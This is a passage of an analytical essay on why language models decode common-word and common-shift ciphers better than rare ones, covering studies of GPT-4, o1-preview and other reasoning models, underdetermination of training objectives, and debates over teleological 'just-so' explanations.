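GPT-4's results combined the last three patterns. Accuracy fell as the shift grew from 1 to 12, jumped at 13, and recovered between 20 and 25. It was also much higher on common words. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends. In a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a right answer while holding the others fixed, the probability of the answer, the frequency of the shift in web text and the number of steps all had significant effects. The probability of the coded word had no significant effect.

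Some errors came from shifting letters in the wrong direction. For example, GPT-4 often decoded letters with a shift of 20 as if the shift were 6. At a shift of 13, both directions lead to the same letter, so this mistake doesn't change the answer. Part of the jump in accuracy at 13 could therefore be unrelated to how common rot-13 is.

### Wrong steps and right answers

Prabhakar and colleagues also checked whether GPT-4's final word matched the letters in its chain of thought. If the letters are S, T, A and Z, the answer should be "STAZ", but a model that favors probable text may write "STAY". The table shows the results for 100 common words and 100 nonsense words on each of two shifts.

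| Shift and words | All letters in the chain right | Final answer right | Wrong chain, right answer | Right chain, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-4, common | 26 | 53 | 34 | 7 |
| Rot-4, nonsense | 21 | 8 | 1 | 14 |
| Rot-13, common | 16 | 70 | 55 | 1 |
| Rot-13, nonsense | 16 | 26 | 19 | 9 |

On rot-13, GPT-4 wrote an entirely correct chain for 16 common words and 16 nonsense words, but its final answers were right for 70 common words and 26 nonsense words. Most of the effect of output probability therefore seems to arise when the model puts the letters together. One wrong letter makes a chain count as wrong, and a common word with one wrong letter is easy to repair.

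The table also helps explain the jump in accuracy at rot-13. GPT-4's chains were no better on rot-13 than on rot-4, so confusion about direction cannot explain its better answers. It reached the right answer from a wrong chain for 19 nonsense words on rot-13 and for only one on rot-4. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that on rot-13 GPT-4 could also go straight from the coded word to the answer, because it had seen so much rot-13 in training. They also report that final answers were generally less accurate than the chains, but in this table that is true only of nonsense words in rot-4.

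To test whether the written letters mattered, the researchers prompted GPT-4 to work through the same steps but write an asterisk in place of each letter. Accuracy fell back to roughly what it was without a chain of thought. Errors in the prompt's worked example made little difference. The letters help because they become part of the text from which the model predicts its answer. In terms of Bayes' rule, they give the model better evidence about the message but don't change its prior, which favors common words.

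### o1-preview

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the matched-pair tests on o1-preview, the September 2024 version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. They left out tasks with many questions because each query was expensive.

The model was more accurate on likely answers in all four tasks that varied answer probability, which were decoding ciphers, decoding Pig Latin, swapping articles and reversing lists. On ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable, compared with 13% to 51% for GPT-4. The newer model was far more accurate on both kinds of sentence, but the gap between its highest and lowest scores was no smaller than GPT-4's.

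Task probability seemed to matter much less. o1-preview scored about the same on the common and rare versions of each of five tasks. For example, it formed acronyms correctly 100% of the time from words' first letters, the common version, and 99.9% of the time from their second letters, the rare one. GPT-4 had scored 76% and 3%.

Equal scores near 100% are weak evidence of equal difficulty because of a ceiling effect, where even a large difference in odds makes little difference to accuracy. If a model has 99% accuracy on the rare version of a task, and its odds of answering correctly are 7.4 times higher on the common version, its accuracy on the common version is 99.9%. A test with 100 questions will usually miss that difference.

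McCoy and colleagues therefore made two of the tasks harder. In the new sorting task, every word began with "i", so the model had to compare at least the second letters. With this change, o1-preview did substantially better at alphabetical order than at reverse alphabetical order. For ciphers, they used less probable sentences. o1-preview decoded rot-13 and rot-12 about equally well when the sentences were most probable, but it did better on rot-13 when they were of medium or low probability. Task rarity thus hurt performance more when the answer was improbable, as the derivation from noisy learning predicts.

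The length of the chain of thought was another measure of difficulty. OpenAI hid the text of the chain from users but reported its token count. On all four output-probability tasks, o1-preview tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more tokens for rot-12 than for rot-13, and for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although its accuracy was nearly identical within each pair. For the other three pairs, the token counts were almost the same.

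Token counts can show a difference that accuracy hides, but not its cause. Second-letter acronyms may simply take more work, so the cipher result is stronger evidence of a probability effect.

### Two explanations

McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible sources of o1-preview's sensitivity to probability. The model still generates text by predicting tokens, so a bias toward probable text could enter while it writes its hidden chain of thought, just as one did when GPT-4 turned a chain of letters into a word. The model might also choose among several chains, and it could favor the one whose answer looks most plausible.

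Choosing which answers to accept could produce both the accuracy gap and the longer chains. In an example with invented numbers, a model decodes a message correctly on 90% of attempts. It accepts every answer that looks like normal English, but rejects half of the odd-looking ones and starts again.

| Correct answer | Accepted and right, per attempt | Accepted and wrong, per attempt | Final accuracy | Average attempts |
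|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sentence (errors look odd) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 95% | 1.05 |
| Odd sentence (errors look ordinary) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 82% | 1.82 |

The model decodes both kinds of message equally well, but it also checks whether the answer makes sense, which lowers its accuracy on unusual sentences and lengthens its chains of thought.

Because OpenAI hid the chains, the researchers could not tell which explanation was right. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) asked two open reasoning models with visible chains, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, to decode nonsense words written in shift ciphers. Both models repeatedly questioned correct or possible decodings because the decoded words did not make sense in English, and QwQ often reached the token limit without giving an answer. This supports a bias in choosing, though it doesn't rule out a bias in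 writing as well.

McCoy and colleagues consider the results consistent with their method. They expect reasoning training to make a model good at tasks with definite procedures, and next-token training, which o1 probably also went through, to leave some sensitivity to probability. They therefore want an analysis to cover every stage of training, which is sensible. But because the two objectives should have opposing effects on this sensitivity, the method would have been consistent with almost any reduction in it. To predict the size of the reduction, we need an account of what the reward changes.

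### How a reward brings out a rare skill

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, offer such an account for a simple task. The model has to give the product of a list of values, each +1 or −1. For +1, −1, −1, the answer is +1. Computing the product in one step is very hard for a neural network, because changing any one value reverses the answer, but computing it one value at a time is easy. In the training text, a share *p* of the examples show the running product after each value, and the rest show only the answer.

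Next-token prediction rewards a model for reproducing this mixture. The model quickly learns to write the long examples correctly, but on the short ones it can only guess. At a temperature of 1, it gives a long response with probability *p*, so its accuracy is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}.$$

When *p* is 25%, this is 62.5%. At temperature zero, however, the model does no better than chance unless *p* is greater than about a third.

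We can derive this threshold from Bayes' rule. A long example always starts with the first value in the list, and a guess matches that value half the time. After the model has written it, the probability that it is in a long example is

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)/2} = \frac{2p}{1+p}.$$

The model continues only if this is greater than one half, which requires *p* to be greater than one third. Otherwise it stops after one token, and its answer is a guess.

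Now suppose that training rewards correct answers by having the model learn only from its correct responses. Long responses are always right and short ones are right half the time, so each round doubles the odds of a long response. If *p*, the probability of a long response, starts at 25%, it rises to 40% after one round, which is above the threshold. If it starts at 1%, it takes six rounds to pass the threshold.

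In the experiments, a small transformer was trained to multiply 50 values, and 25% of its training examples were long. At temperature zero, its accuracy was still at chance after 12.8 million examples. Reinforcement learning then raised its accuracy to 100% within relatively few more examples and lengthened its responses from one token to 50. Reinforcement learning could fail if it started before the model had learned the long procedure. Tsilivis and colleagues report the same behavior in models that learned multiplication and in Llama 3 8B on mathematics problems.

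A base model may learn a slow, general procedure from the few worked examples in its training text but seldom use it, because text usually gives an answer without the steps. Rewarding correct answers makes the model use the procedure. This would explain why o1-preview improved so much on rare versions of tasks. A checker that marks answers right or wrong also gives no credit for plausible mistakes, whereas human raters might.

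The theory assumes that the training text already contains correct worked examples. It also assumes that a model carries out the long procedure reliably once it has learned it, so the theory cannot explain why output probability still affected o1-preview. Explaining that requires the noise in individual steps that Prabhakar and colleagues measured.

### Later tests on ciphers

Musawi and Lu designed their benchmark so that a model could not do well by having seen the questions before. Anyone can generate new shift-cipher messages of the same difficulty. They used 25 ordinary texts and 25 made of nonsense words. GPT-4o, which has no reasoning training, did best when it could write out its steps.

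| GPT-4o decoding | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The researchers suggest that GPT-4o had memorized encoded forms of common words for a shift of 3, the best-known shift in tutorials. That fits the finding that this shift was no easier than others on nonsense. But ordinary words were also far easier than nonsense at shifts of 6 and 9, where there are few encoded words to memorize, so output probability better explains those results.

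Their evidence on reasoning models is thin. QwQ-32B correctly encoded five of 25 ordinary texts (20%) at a shift of 3 and two of 25 (8%) at each of the other two shifts. Qwen2.5-32B, an earlier Alibaba model of the same size without reasoning training, got none right. They could try only one example on DeepSeek-R1 because its servers were overloaded. It decoded the message correctly but failed all five times to encode "rakibo zlmqwe", which should become "udnler coptzh". Its wrong answers included "udnler copthz" and "udnelr coptzh", which are no more English-like than the right answer, so a preference for common words can't explain the errors. The model had the right letters in its chain of thought but put them together incorrectly.

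Li, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *CipherBank*, tested additional reasoning models on nine ciphers. They gave each model three encoded messages with their solutions, and it had to work out the cipher and decode a fourth. On rot-13, DeepSeek-R1 scored 73% and the full version of o1 scored 60%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the researchers classed as an ordinary chat model, scored 83%. On Atbash, a cipher that swaps A with Z, B with Y and so on, o1 scored 79%. Rot-13 is probably the more common cipher in text, so o1's higher score on Atbash doesn't follow task probability. However, Atbash has no shift to identify, and identifying the cipher was a large part of the test. When the prompt named the cipher, R1's accuracy across the benchmark rose by about 32 points.

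Li and colleagues also found that models often replaced words with synonyms, decoding part of a message and guessing the rest from context. When they added noise to the 40 most predictable texts, which makes such guessing less useful, every model did worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 59% to 25%, and o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, fell from 24% to 6%. This is good evidence that output probability affected a second OpenAI reasoning model, although noise may also make the text harder to process in other ways.

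Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) give the most detailed breakdown by shift in *STRATEGY-INDUCT*. They sampled 25 words for each of the 25 shifts and did not let the models use code.

| Model | Reasoning training | Accuracy with a plain chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | No | 44.2% |
| GPT-4o | No | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Yes | 80.0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 93.6% |
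| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 97.4% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 98.4% |

At high effort, o3-mini made 10 errors on 625 words, so this test also has a ceiling problem. Chen and colleagues used only words from the most probable group, so their results cannot show whether output probability matters. Their breakdown by shift gives the improvement from a new kind of prompt over the plain one, but not each model's accuracy. In the largest ordinary models, the new prompts helped more on uncommon shifts, as we would expect if the models were already weaker on those shifts.

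Another of the researchers' prompts asked models to choose a strategy before decoding, and o3-mini's accuracy at high effort fell to 24.6%. They attribute this largely to answers in the wrong format. A tester who saw only the accuracy score could easily mistake this formatting problem for a failure of reasoning.

The newest models that Chen and colleagues tested in their 2026 paper date from early 2025. Cheng and colleagues, who also used shift ciphers, studied small instruction-tuned models. Searches of recent preprints turned up no repeat of the o1-preview tests on a model released in 2026. The range from 47% to 92% describes one model from September 2024, and current models may well do much better. To test whether probability effects remain in them, researchers would need to use messages long and improbable enough to cause errors, and to count tokens as well as correct answers.

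### What running code removes

A short Python program handles every cipher shift equally well, and it treats "chanted" and "changed" alike because it has no record of which words are common. McCoy and colleagues suggest components like this, which make no probabilistic judgments, as one possible way to address the limitations they found in o1.

Musawi and Lu asked GPT-4o to write a decoding or encoding function and then give the answer itself, without running the function. Its answers were no better than with other prompts. When the researchers ran the functions, every one gave the right output, whatever the shift and whether or not the words were nonsense, so GPT-4o had written correct procedures that it could not reliably carry out itself.

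In another test, having GPT-4o list what each letter becomes before answering was not enough either. Its lists for ordinary texts were all correct, but at a shift of 9 only 2% of its answers were correct. It failed at applying the list one letter at a time, which is the step that a program would do for it.

A model that can run code still has to choose the right procedure, copy the message into the program and report the result. Choosing is easy for a shift cipher, because only one number changes between rot-13 and rot-12. When a rule differs from a familiar one in a less obvious way, as in a rare variant of Pig Latin, the model might write the program for the common version. To copy a coded message, the model must reproduce improbable text exactly, although that text is in the prompt. When it reports the result, a model could still "correct" an odd word, as GPT-4 did with 14 of the 21 nonsense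 words that it had spelled out correctly in rot-4. Copying a whole word from a program's output should be easier than assembling it from separate letters, but none of these studies measured how often models copy such words incorrectly.

A program also helps only when the input determines the answer, so it would not correct the models' errors about birthdays.

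## Why one training objective is compatible with many behaviors

Two models can satisfy the same training objective equally well and still behave differently. Researchers call this underdetermination, and it limits teleological analysis in several ways. The objective does not determine how a model handles prompts unlike its training text. We cannot easily work backward from a model's mistakes to its objective. Describing the same objective in different words can also lead to different predictions.

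### Two models with the same loss

The average loss weights each context by how often it occurs, so the model can assign any probabilities in a context that never occurs without changing its loss. The true probability of a token is how often the context occurs with that token after it, divided by how often the context occurs at all. In a context that never occurs, both numbers are zero, so even an ideal predictor's probabilities are undefined.

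Suppose every shift-cipher message in a collection of text uses a shift of 13, and a sentence before each message states the shift. Model A moves each letter back by the stated number. Model B ignores the number and always moves letters back by 13. Otherwise the models are identical. Both decode "Fgnl urer" as "Stay here", and both give every token in the collection the same probability, so their losses are equal. If a user asks for "Efmk tqdq" to be decoded with a shift of 12, model A answers "Stay here" and model B answers "Rszx gdqd". An otherwise identical model that produced unrelated text for every shift except 13 would also have the same loss.

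Testing the models on fresh text from the same source would not distinguish them, because that text would contain no rot-12 either. Adding a few rot-12 messages would hardly help, because text that rare adds almost nothing to the loss.

Most possible prompts never occur in training. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and 15 trillion tokens of training text contain at most 15 trillion of them. Most new prompts resemble old ones, and a network's answers to different prompts are not independent, because they all depend on the same parameters. How the network generalizes to a new prompt depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies that come from its design, its optimizer and its random starting point.

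D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give an example from epidemiology where we can calculate how much two equally good models can differ. A standard epidemic model has a transmission rate, β, and an average infectious period of *D* days. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D* per day, so we can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not β or *D* separately. The two models in the table fit the early data equally well. The peak share of the population infectious at once is given by a standard formula for this model, 1 − (1 + ln(β*D*))/(β*D*).

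| β | *D* | Early growth rate per day | People infected by each early case | Share of population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 days | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| 0.15 | 20 days | 0.10 | 3 | 30% |

When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early cases, their forecast depended on the value of *D* the fitting procedure started from. Epidemiologists deal with this by adding information that the case counts lack, such as measurements of how the virus behaves in patients and how often people meet.

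### Copies that disagree

Real networks diverge in this way too. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with BERT, an early Google language model pretrained to fill in hidden words. They trained 100 copies of it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started with the same pretrained parameters and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of those examples and the random starting values of the final layer, which outputs the judgment.

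The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs that a model would get wrong if it only checked whether the second sentence reused the words of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor", though both use the same words. Random guessing would score 50% on these tests.

| Test | Example of a false inference | Lowest copy | Highest copy | Average |
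|---|---|---|---|---|
| New examples like the training ones | | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Phrase with a preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists → The artists saw the manager | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive sentence | The student was stopped by the doctor → The student stopped the doctor | 0% | 4% | 1% |

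On the ordinary test, pairs of copies gave the same label to 93% of the examples on average. A developer who picked a copy by its score on that test could have ended up with a model that never handled a swapped subject and object correctly, or with one that usually did.

According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues (2022) found that the copies that did well on these sentences and those that did badly lie in separate basins of the loss. Roughly, this means no easy path of low-loss parameter settings connects the two groups. Training had led them to different solutions, rather than to better and worse versions of the same one.

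By contrast, every copy failed on the passive sentences. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two sources of failure that help explain the difference. Sometimes a bad habit helps a model fit the training data. For example, doctors had drawn on the skin around lesions they suspected were cancerous, and an image classifier learned to rely on the ink. Any model that fits such data well will use the ink, so every copy should have the defect. In other cases, good and bad habits fit the data equally well, and chance determines which one a copy learns.

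This suggests a way to check teleological predictions. If a failure follows from the objective and the training text, it should appear in every copy of a model, so the objective did not determine a failure that appears in only some copies.

The BERT study held pretraining fixed. D'Amour and colleagues varied it too. They pretrained five BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, then trained 20 copies of each on the same sentence task. Accuracy on ordinary examples stayed between 83.4% and 84.4%, and its rank correlation with accuracy on the misleading sentences was 0.07, indistinguishable from zero. The pretraining seed affected the results even after the later training.

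The researchers also tested the five pretrained models for social stereotypes. Overall scores spanned 3.35 points, a wider range than that of the top six models on the public leaderboard, even though those six differed in size, design and training text. The five models varied less in how well they rejected nonsensical completions than in how often they preferred stereotyped ones. Rejecting nonsense is closer to what pretraining rewards, so we would expect the models to agree more on it.

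These are old results on small models, and BERT does not predict the next token. Pretraining on trillions of tokens includes so many sentences with reversed subjects and objects that this particular disagreement would probably disappear. McCoy, Min and Linzen suggested more varied training data as a remedy, along with networks that have stronger inductive biases. More data leaves fewer situations in which the loss doesn't determine a model's behavior, but it cannot eliminate them all.

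### Working backward from the failures

A model trained to predict the next token should do better on likely sentences than on unlikely ones. But a model that shows this pattern was not necessarily trained to predict the next token, and McCoy, Yao and colleagues acknowledge that other objectives could produce the same effect.

By Bayes' rule, such an effect is weak evidence about the training objective. Suppose we know nothing about how a model was trained and consider next-token prediction and some other objective on text equally likely. The probabilities in the two middle columns are invented.

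| What we observe | Chance with next-token training | Chance with the other objective | Probability of next-token training afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better on likely sentences | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| Much better at the next line of a poem than the previous one | 0.90 | 0.10 | 90% |

The first observation confirms a prediction but is almost no evidence about the objective. The poem test is informative because LLaDA, a model trained by diffusion, had only a small gap between the two directions. To support a claim about next-token prediction in particular, a researcher has to find a behavior that other objectives would not produce.

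The 2023 preprint by McCoy and colleagues lists eleven "embers of autoregression", some tested by the researchers and six drawn from earlier work. They attribute only two of those six to the training task: difficulty with tasks that depend on meaning, and the inability to revise text already produced. They trace social biases and odd memorized passages to the training text. They trace sensitivity to tokenization and trouble combining familiar parts in new ways to the architecture. These attributions are consistent with their method, which considers all three factors, and they mean that a failure on the list may have little to do with predicting the next token.

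Failures can come from steps outside the network. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) divides response generation into stages: splitting the prompt into tokens, scoring the possible next tokens, selecting one and adding it to the text. A model with perfect probabilities could still give a poor answer if the selection rule misses the most probable sentence.

Boman proposes changing one stage at a time and measuring how much the error rate falls, but he warns that a fall does not show that the stage was the only cause. Suppose a model miscounts the letters in 60% of words, and having it spell each word first reduces this to 10%. More training on counting might also reduce it to 10%. Each change would then remove 50 points of error. These reductions can't be separate shares of the original error, because they add up to 100 points and the original error was only 60.

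Tokenization does not make letter counting impossible, although people often blame it for letter-counting errors. To count the Ds in a word, a model could in principle store the number of Ds in every token in its vocabulary and add up the numbers for the word's tokens. Boman cites a 2024 study by Fu and colleagues that found that word and token frequency, another plausible explanation, had little effect across several models. Errors depended more on the length of the word, its number of tokens and how often a letter repeated. Boman reports no experiments of his own, but he contributes a way to design tests.

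Recovering an objective is easier with access to the training process. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin, 2026) describes a tool for analyzing preference training that requires versions of the model saved throughout this training and the reward score for each response. A language model examines how the responses changed and proposes objectives in plain English, such as conciseness. The tool keeps the proposal that best explains the reward not yet accounted for, checks that other language models can apply the description consistently, and repeats the process.

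In experiments with open-source reward models, the resulting lists reportedly captured over 90% of the reward's behavior. In a safety case study, the tool showed that training was making a model more willing to discuss illegal acts, a change other methods rarely detected.

This method is useful for finding out what a reward encourages, but it starts with known reward scores and translates them into words. It does not infer an unknown objective from a finished model or address pretraining. Chen and his coauthors argue that methods without saved versions of a model have trouble separating what the reward reinforced from tendencies the model already had.

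Even with the scores, the translation may not be unique. If the thorough responses in a data set are always the long ones, a reward for thoroughness and a reward for length fit the data equally well, just as many pairs of β and *D* fit the early weeks of an epidemic.

### Two descriptions of the same loss

We have described pretraining as predicting the next token. Because the probability of a text is the product of its next-token probabilities, the loss summed over a document equals the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole document:

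$$-\sum_{k}\ln P(x_k \mid x_1,\dots,x_{k-1}) = -\ln P(x_1,\dots,x_K).$$

We can describe pretraining as teaching a model to predict the next token or, equally, to imitate whatever process produced the text. Both descriptions refer to the same loss, and the same ideal predictor minimizes it, but they suggest different expectations about real models.

McCoy and colleagues advise us to see a model that does mathematics as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems". This view leads us to look for errors wherever word statistics are sparse. Someone who thinks of the model as imitating the source of the text would reason that people use the same procedure to write in rot-12 and rot-13, and that a good imitator would learn it.

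| Case | Expected from "predict the next word" | Expected from "imitate whatever produced the text" | What researchers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a rot-12 message | Much harder than rot-13 | About as easy as rot-13 | GPT-4 got less than 3% right |
| Reading a sequence generated by hidden states | Learns what comes next | Learns the hidden states and what they imply for later tokens | Small transformers represented the hidden states, including information about the entire future |

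Each description fits one row well and the other badly. A researcher who could switch between them after seeing the result would never be wrong, and critics saw the same weakness in the revision step of rational analysis. The descriptions imply the same behavior for a perfect predictor, so they must differ on how an imperfect one falls short. Calling the model a "next-word predictor" assumes that it falls back on word statistics, and calling it an "imitator of the source" assumes that it finds the underlying procedure, but neither assumption is part of the loss.

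McCoy, Yao and colleagues write that once we recognize that language models are statistical next-word predictors, it becomes remarkable that the models can do rot-13 at all. This comes close to admitting that their description can set expectations too low.

### Where models agree

The objective is, however, a strong constraint on ordinary text. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared 1,418 snapshots of language models taken during pretraining. The models had between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, and each was trained on one of two text collections. Most were transformers, but the researchers also trained models with two other designs, Mamba and RWKV.

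They measured the probability that each snapshot gave to tens of thousands of words in web sentences that none of the models had trained on. They tried to predict those probabilities from three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the four words before it, and how similar its meaning is to that of the preceding text.

All the models went through the same phases. At first, their predictions increasingly followed plain word frequency. Then frequency influenced them less and the four preceding words influenced them more. Finally, the balance between the two began to settle. One reason for this order is that knowing how common "the" is helps reduce the loss at every position in a text, while knowing what follows a particular four-word phrase helps only where that phrase appears.

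At the peak of the frequency phase, the three quantities explained between 86% and 98% of the variance in a model's predictions. After the earliest steps of training, they always explained at least half, even in the largest models. The researchers trained the three designs on the same sequences in the same order. From step 80 onward, the correlation between any two of these models' predictions was at least 0.93, whether or not they shared a design, so one model's predictions accounted for at least about 86% of the variance in another's.

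Some findings also support the predictions about output probability. Models continued to give common words more probability than the preceding words justified, and the preference for "changed" over "chanted" is one example of this. Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier work in which models kept wrongly predicting common phrases even as they became larger and trained on more data.

Michaelov and colleagues conclude that next-token prediction may be the largest factor in shaping these phases, and perhaps the decisive one. Changing the models' design, size and training text made little difference to the order of the phases, which supports their claim that these factors matter less. But every model in the study predicted the next token, so they never varied the objective. A model trained by diffusion might go through the same phases, in which case the statistics of text would be a better explanation.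 The Mamba and RWKV models were also small, with at most 169 million parameters, and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens.

The three quantities explain less of large models' behavior late in training, when those models begin to outperform small ones on standard benchmarks. This leaves room for models trained on the same objective to behave differently. The timing of the phases also varied, with larger models reaching them earlier in one model family and later in another.

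The result is compatible with the BERT experiments, where the copies also agreed closely on familiar kinds of text and disagreed on sentences designed to mislead them. The disagreement appeared when the test required a rule that the training examples had not determined. New sentences alone did not cause it, since the web sentences were also new.

### What a prediction has to add

Predicting how a model will handle an unfamiliar prompt requires assumptions about the training text, which solutions are simple, and how the network generalizes. The cipher example shows what each assumption contributes.

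Suppose we add messages with shifts of 1 and 3 to the collection that contained only rot-13. Model B, which always uses 13, gets these wrong, so its loss rises. But a model with separate rules for shifts of 1, 3 and 13 still has the same loss as model A. GPT-4's scores look like those of the model with three rules, while Claude 3, which did well on some rare shifts, seems to have learned something closer to model A's procedure. GPT-4 and Claude 3 were both first trained to predict the next token on large collections of text. We do not know their losses or exact training text, so they only illustrate how the same objective can lead to different outcomes.

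Assuming that training favors simple solutions is not enough to predict a model's behavior. Simplicity can favor one general rule over three special ones, but it can also favor a crude shortcut, depending on which fits the training text. In the BERT study, the shortcut was to say yes whenever the words overlap, which is much simpler than working out who visited whom. The copies leaned toward this shortcut on average, with large differences between them. A rule that is simple to state in English may also be hard for a network, such as multiplying a list of +1s and −1s in a single step.

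The prediction that rot-12 is harder than rot-13 depends heavily on the assumption that networks generalize poorly to new tasks. The next-token objective doesn't imply this, and the prediction would be false for a network trained on the same objective that generalized better. The prediction about likely and unlikely sentences requires only that the model be somewhat unsure of the answer and have a good sense of which sentences are common. We should therefore expect output probability to have a more consistent effect across models than task probability, and the tests on the five models and on o1-preview fit this expectation.

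D'Amour and colleagues recommend treating the result of any such test as applying only to the trained model tested, and not to its design or training method, until someone has repeated the test on models trained with several different random seeds. Repeating the pretraining of a leading model for this purpose would be extremely expensive. Testing models from different companies is a partial substitute. If the results agree, they can show that an effect survives differences in training text, design and later training, but not how much one company's next model would differ if the company trained it twice.

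## What is lost by assuming an ideal learner

An ideal predictor would make none of the errors that McCoy and colleagues predict for deterministic tasks. They therefore have to assume, in addition to the objective, that training leaves the model with a noisy estimate of the likelihood and that the noise is worse on rarer tasks.

Someone could start from the same objective, assume instead that networks learn simple rules exactly, and predict no gap. A successful test therefore supports the objective and the noise premise together. This causes the circularity mentioned earlier, and how serious it is depends on whether anyone can measure the noise independently of the gaps it is supposed to explain.

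### Measuring the noise separately

Every network gives some probability to wrong tokens, but this noise is too small to cause these errors. If "changed" is 100 times more common than "chanted" but the model gives "changed" a likelihood a million times lower, "chanted" is still 10,000 times more probable.

For rot-13, we can estimate the noise from GPT-4's chains of thought on seven-letter words. Every letter was right in 16% of these chains, for common and nonsense words alike. If letters go wrong independently, GPT-4 got about 77% of letters right, since 0.77⁷ is about 0.16. By the earlier formula for near misses, the right word then has a likelihood about 84 times that of a wrong word that differs in one letter. Real words are far more than 84 times as common as strings like "xcbrouw", so we should expect GPT-4 to "correct" many nonsense words. This fits the large gap between common and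 nonsense words in its final answers. The explanation is not circular here, because the 77% estimate comes from the intermediate letters and not from this gap.

The same experiment does not support the assumption about rare tasks, because GPT-4 got letters right no more often on rot-13 than on the rarer rot-4. Counting 13 places gives more chances for error than counting four, which may hide a benefit of familiarity.

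If the premise is right, a model's mistakes should also lean toward common text. GPT-4's mistakes did in the "chanted" experiment, but DeepSeek-R1's mistakes on a single nonsense message did not.

The premise is weakest when opposite results would both support it. McCoy and colleagues say their argument is supported by the success of a version of GPT-4 that can run code, because they expect a next-word predictor to do badly on their tasks and a Python program to do well. If the code hadn't helped, they could have blamed the next-word predictor that wrote it. They also said that running code "seems to be necessary", which was easier to disprove. o1-preview has since weakened that claim by doing well on most of the tasks with a chain of thought.

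### Just-so stories

Biologists and psychologists have argued about explanations of this kind for decades. The reasoning they dispute has four steps.

1. A trait or behavior exists to solve some problem.
2. We can work out the best solution to that problem.
3. The trait matches the best solution, perhaps after we allow for some limits.
4. The trait is therefore the way it is because it solves the problem.

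McCoy and colleagues caution their readers by citing a famous attack on the first step. In *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, Gould and Lewontin (1979) complained that biologists divided an organism into separate traits and made up an adaptive story for each. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that form whenever a dome is put on round arches. Mosaics fill the ones in St Mark's in Venice so well that a visitor might think the builders wanted the spaces for the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin also objected that when a trait was not ideal, biologists put this down to a trade-off with some other need, so that imperfection too became a result of adaptation.

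Training lowers a language model's loss because developers wrote the code to do that, but a particular behavior can still be a byproduct that did not help lower it. GPT-4's habit of answering rot-10 messages with lines from *Hamlet* probably never lowered its loss. Training put almost no pressure on how the network responds to such messages.

James McClelland and colleagues argued in 2010 that a mind's thought and behavior emerge from large numbers of simple processes, and that a description of the optimal solution, though sometimes useful, may not correspond to anything in those processes. On this view, some behavior has a mechanism but serves no function.

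Some psychologists have criticized the second and third steps, in a field where many researchers model the mind as doing Bayesian inference. *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* (Bowers and Davis, 2012) argued that a modeler can alter the priors, the likelihoods and the utility function in so many arbitrary ways that the models become unfalsifiable. Suppose people overestimate a rare danger. A modeler can choose a prior that gives danger a high probability, a likelihood that gives reassuring evidence little weight, or a utility function that penalizes a missed danger more than a false alarm. Any of the three makes the overestimate optimal. Bowers and Davis also think that many of the important constraints on the mind come from biology, evolution and processing, and are unrelated to the problem it is solving.

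Matt Jones and Bradley Love had made a similar complaint in 2011 about what they called Bayesian Fundamentalism, which explains behavior from rational principles with little regard for mechanism. In *The imaginary fundamentalists*, Chater, Goodman and colleagues replied that nobody practices it, and that Bayesian researchers study algorithms, attend to the structure of the environment and compare several models. Others thought Jones and Love's criticism was too narrow. *Post hoc rationalism in science* (2011) extends it to any theory that calls a judgment optimal once the data are in. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* argues that researchers who are free to choose both the tasks and the models can make people look optimal.

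Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012) replied in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* that Bowers and Davis had misdescribed why researchers build Bayesian models and had not tested the approach against any specific alternative. They held that showing a solution to be optimal permits a teleological explanation, the kind McCoy and colleagues later gave for language models. Bowers and Davis responded that, in practice, researchers treat a model's success as evidence both for the teleological explanation and for the claim that people are near optimal.

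Thomas Griffiths, the first author of that reply, also coauthored "Embers of Autoregression", so the criticism applies quite directly to the language model work. I would test that work by asking which ingredients the researchers fixed before they saw the results.

McCoy and colleagues took their sentence probabilities and cipher frequencies from outside the models they tested, so they could not adjust either to fit the scores. The objection applies to the amount of noise on each task, which they left open.

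### Building the limits into the optimum

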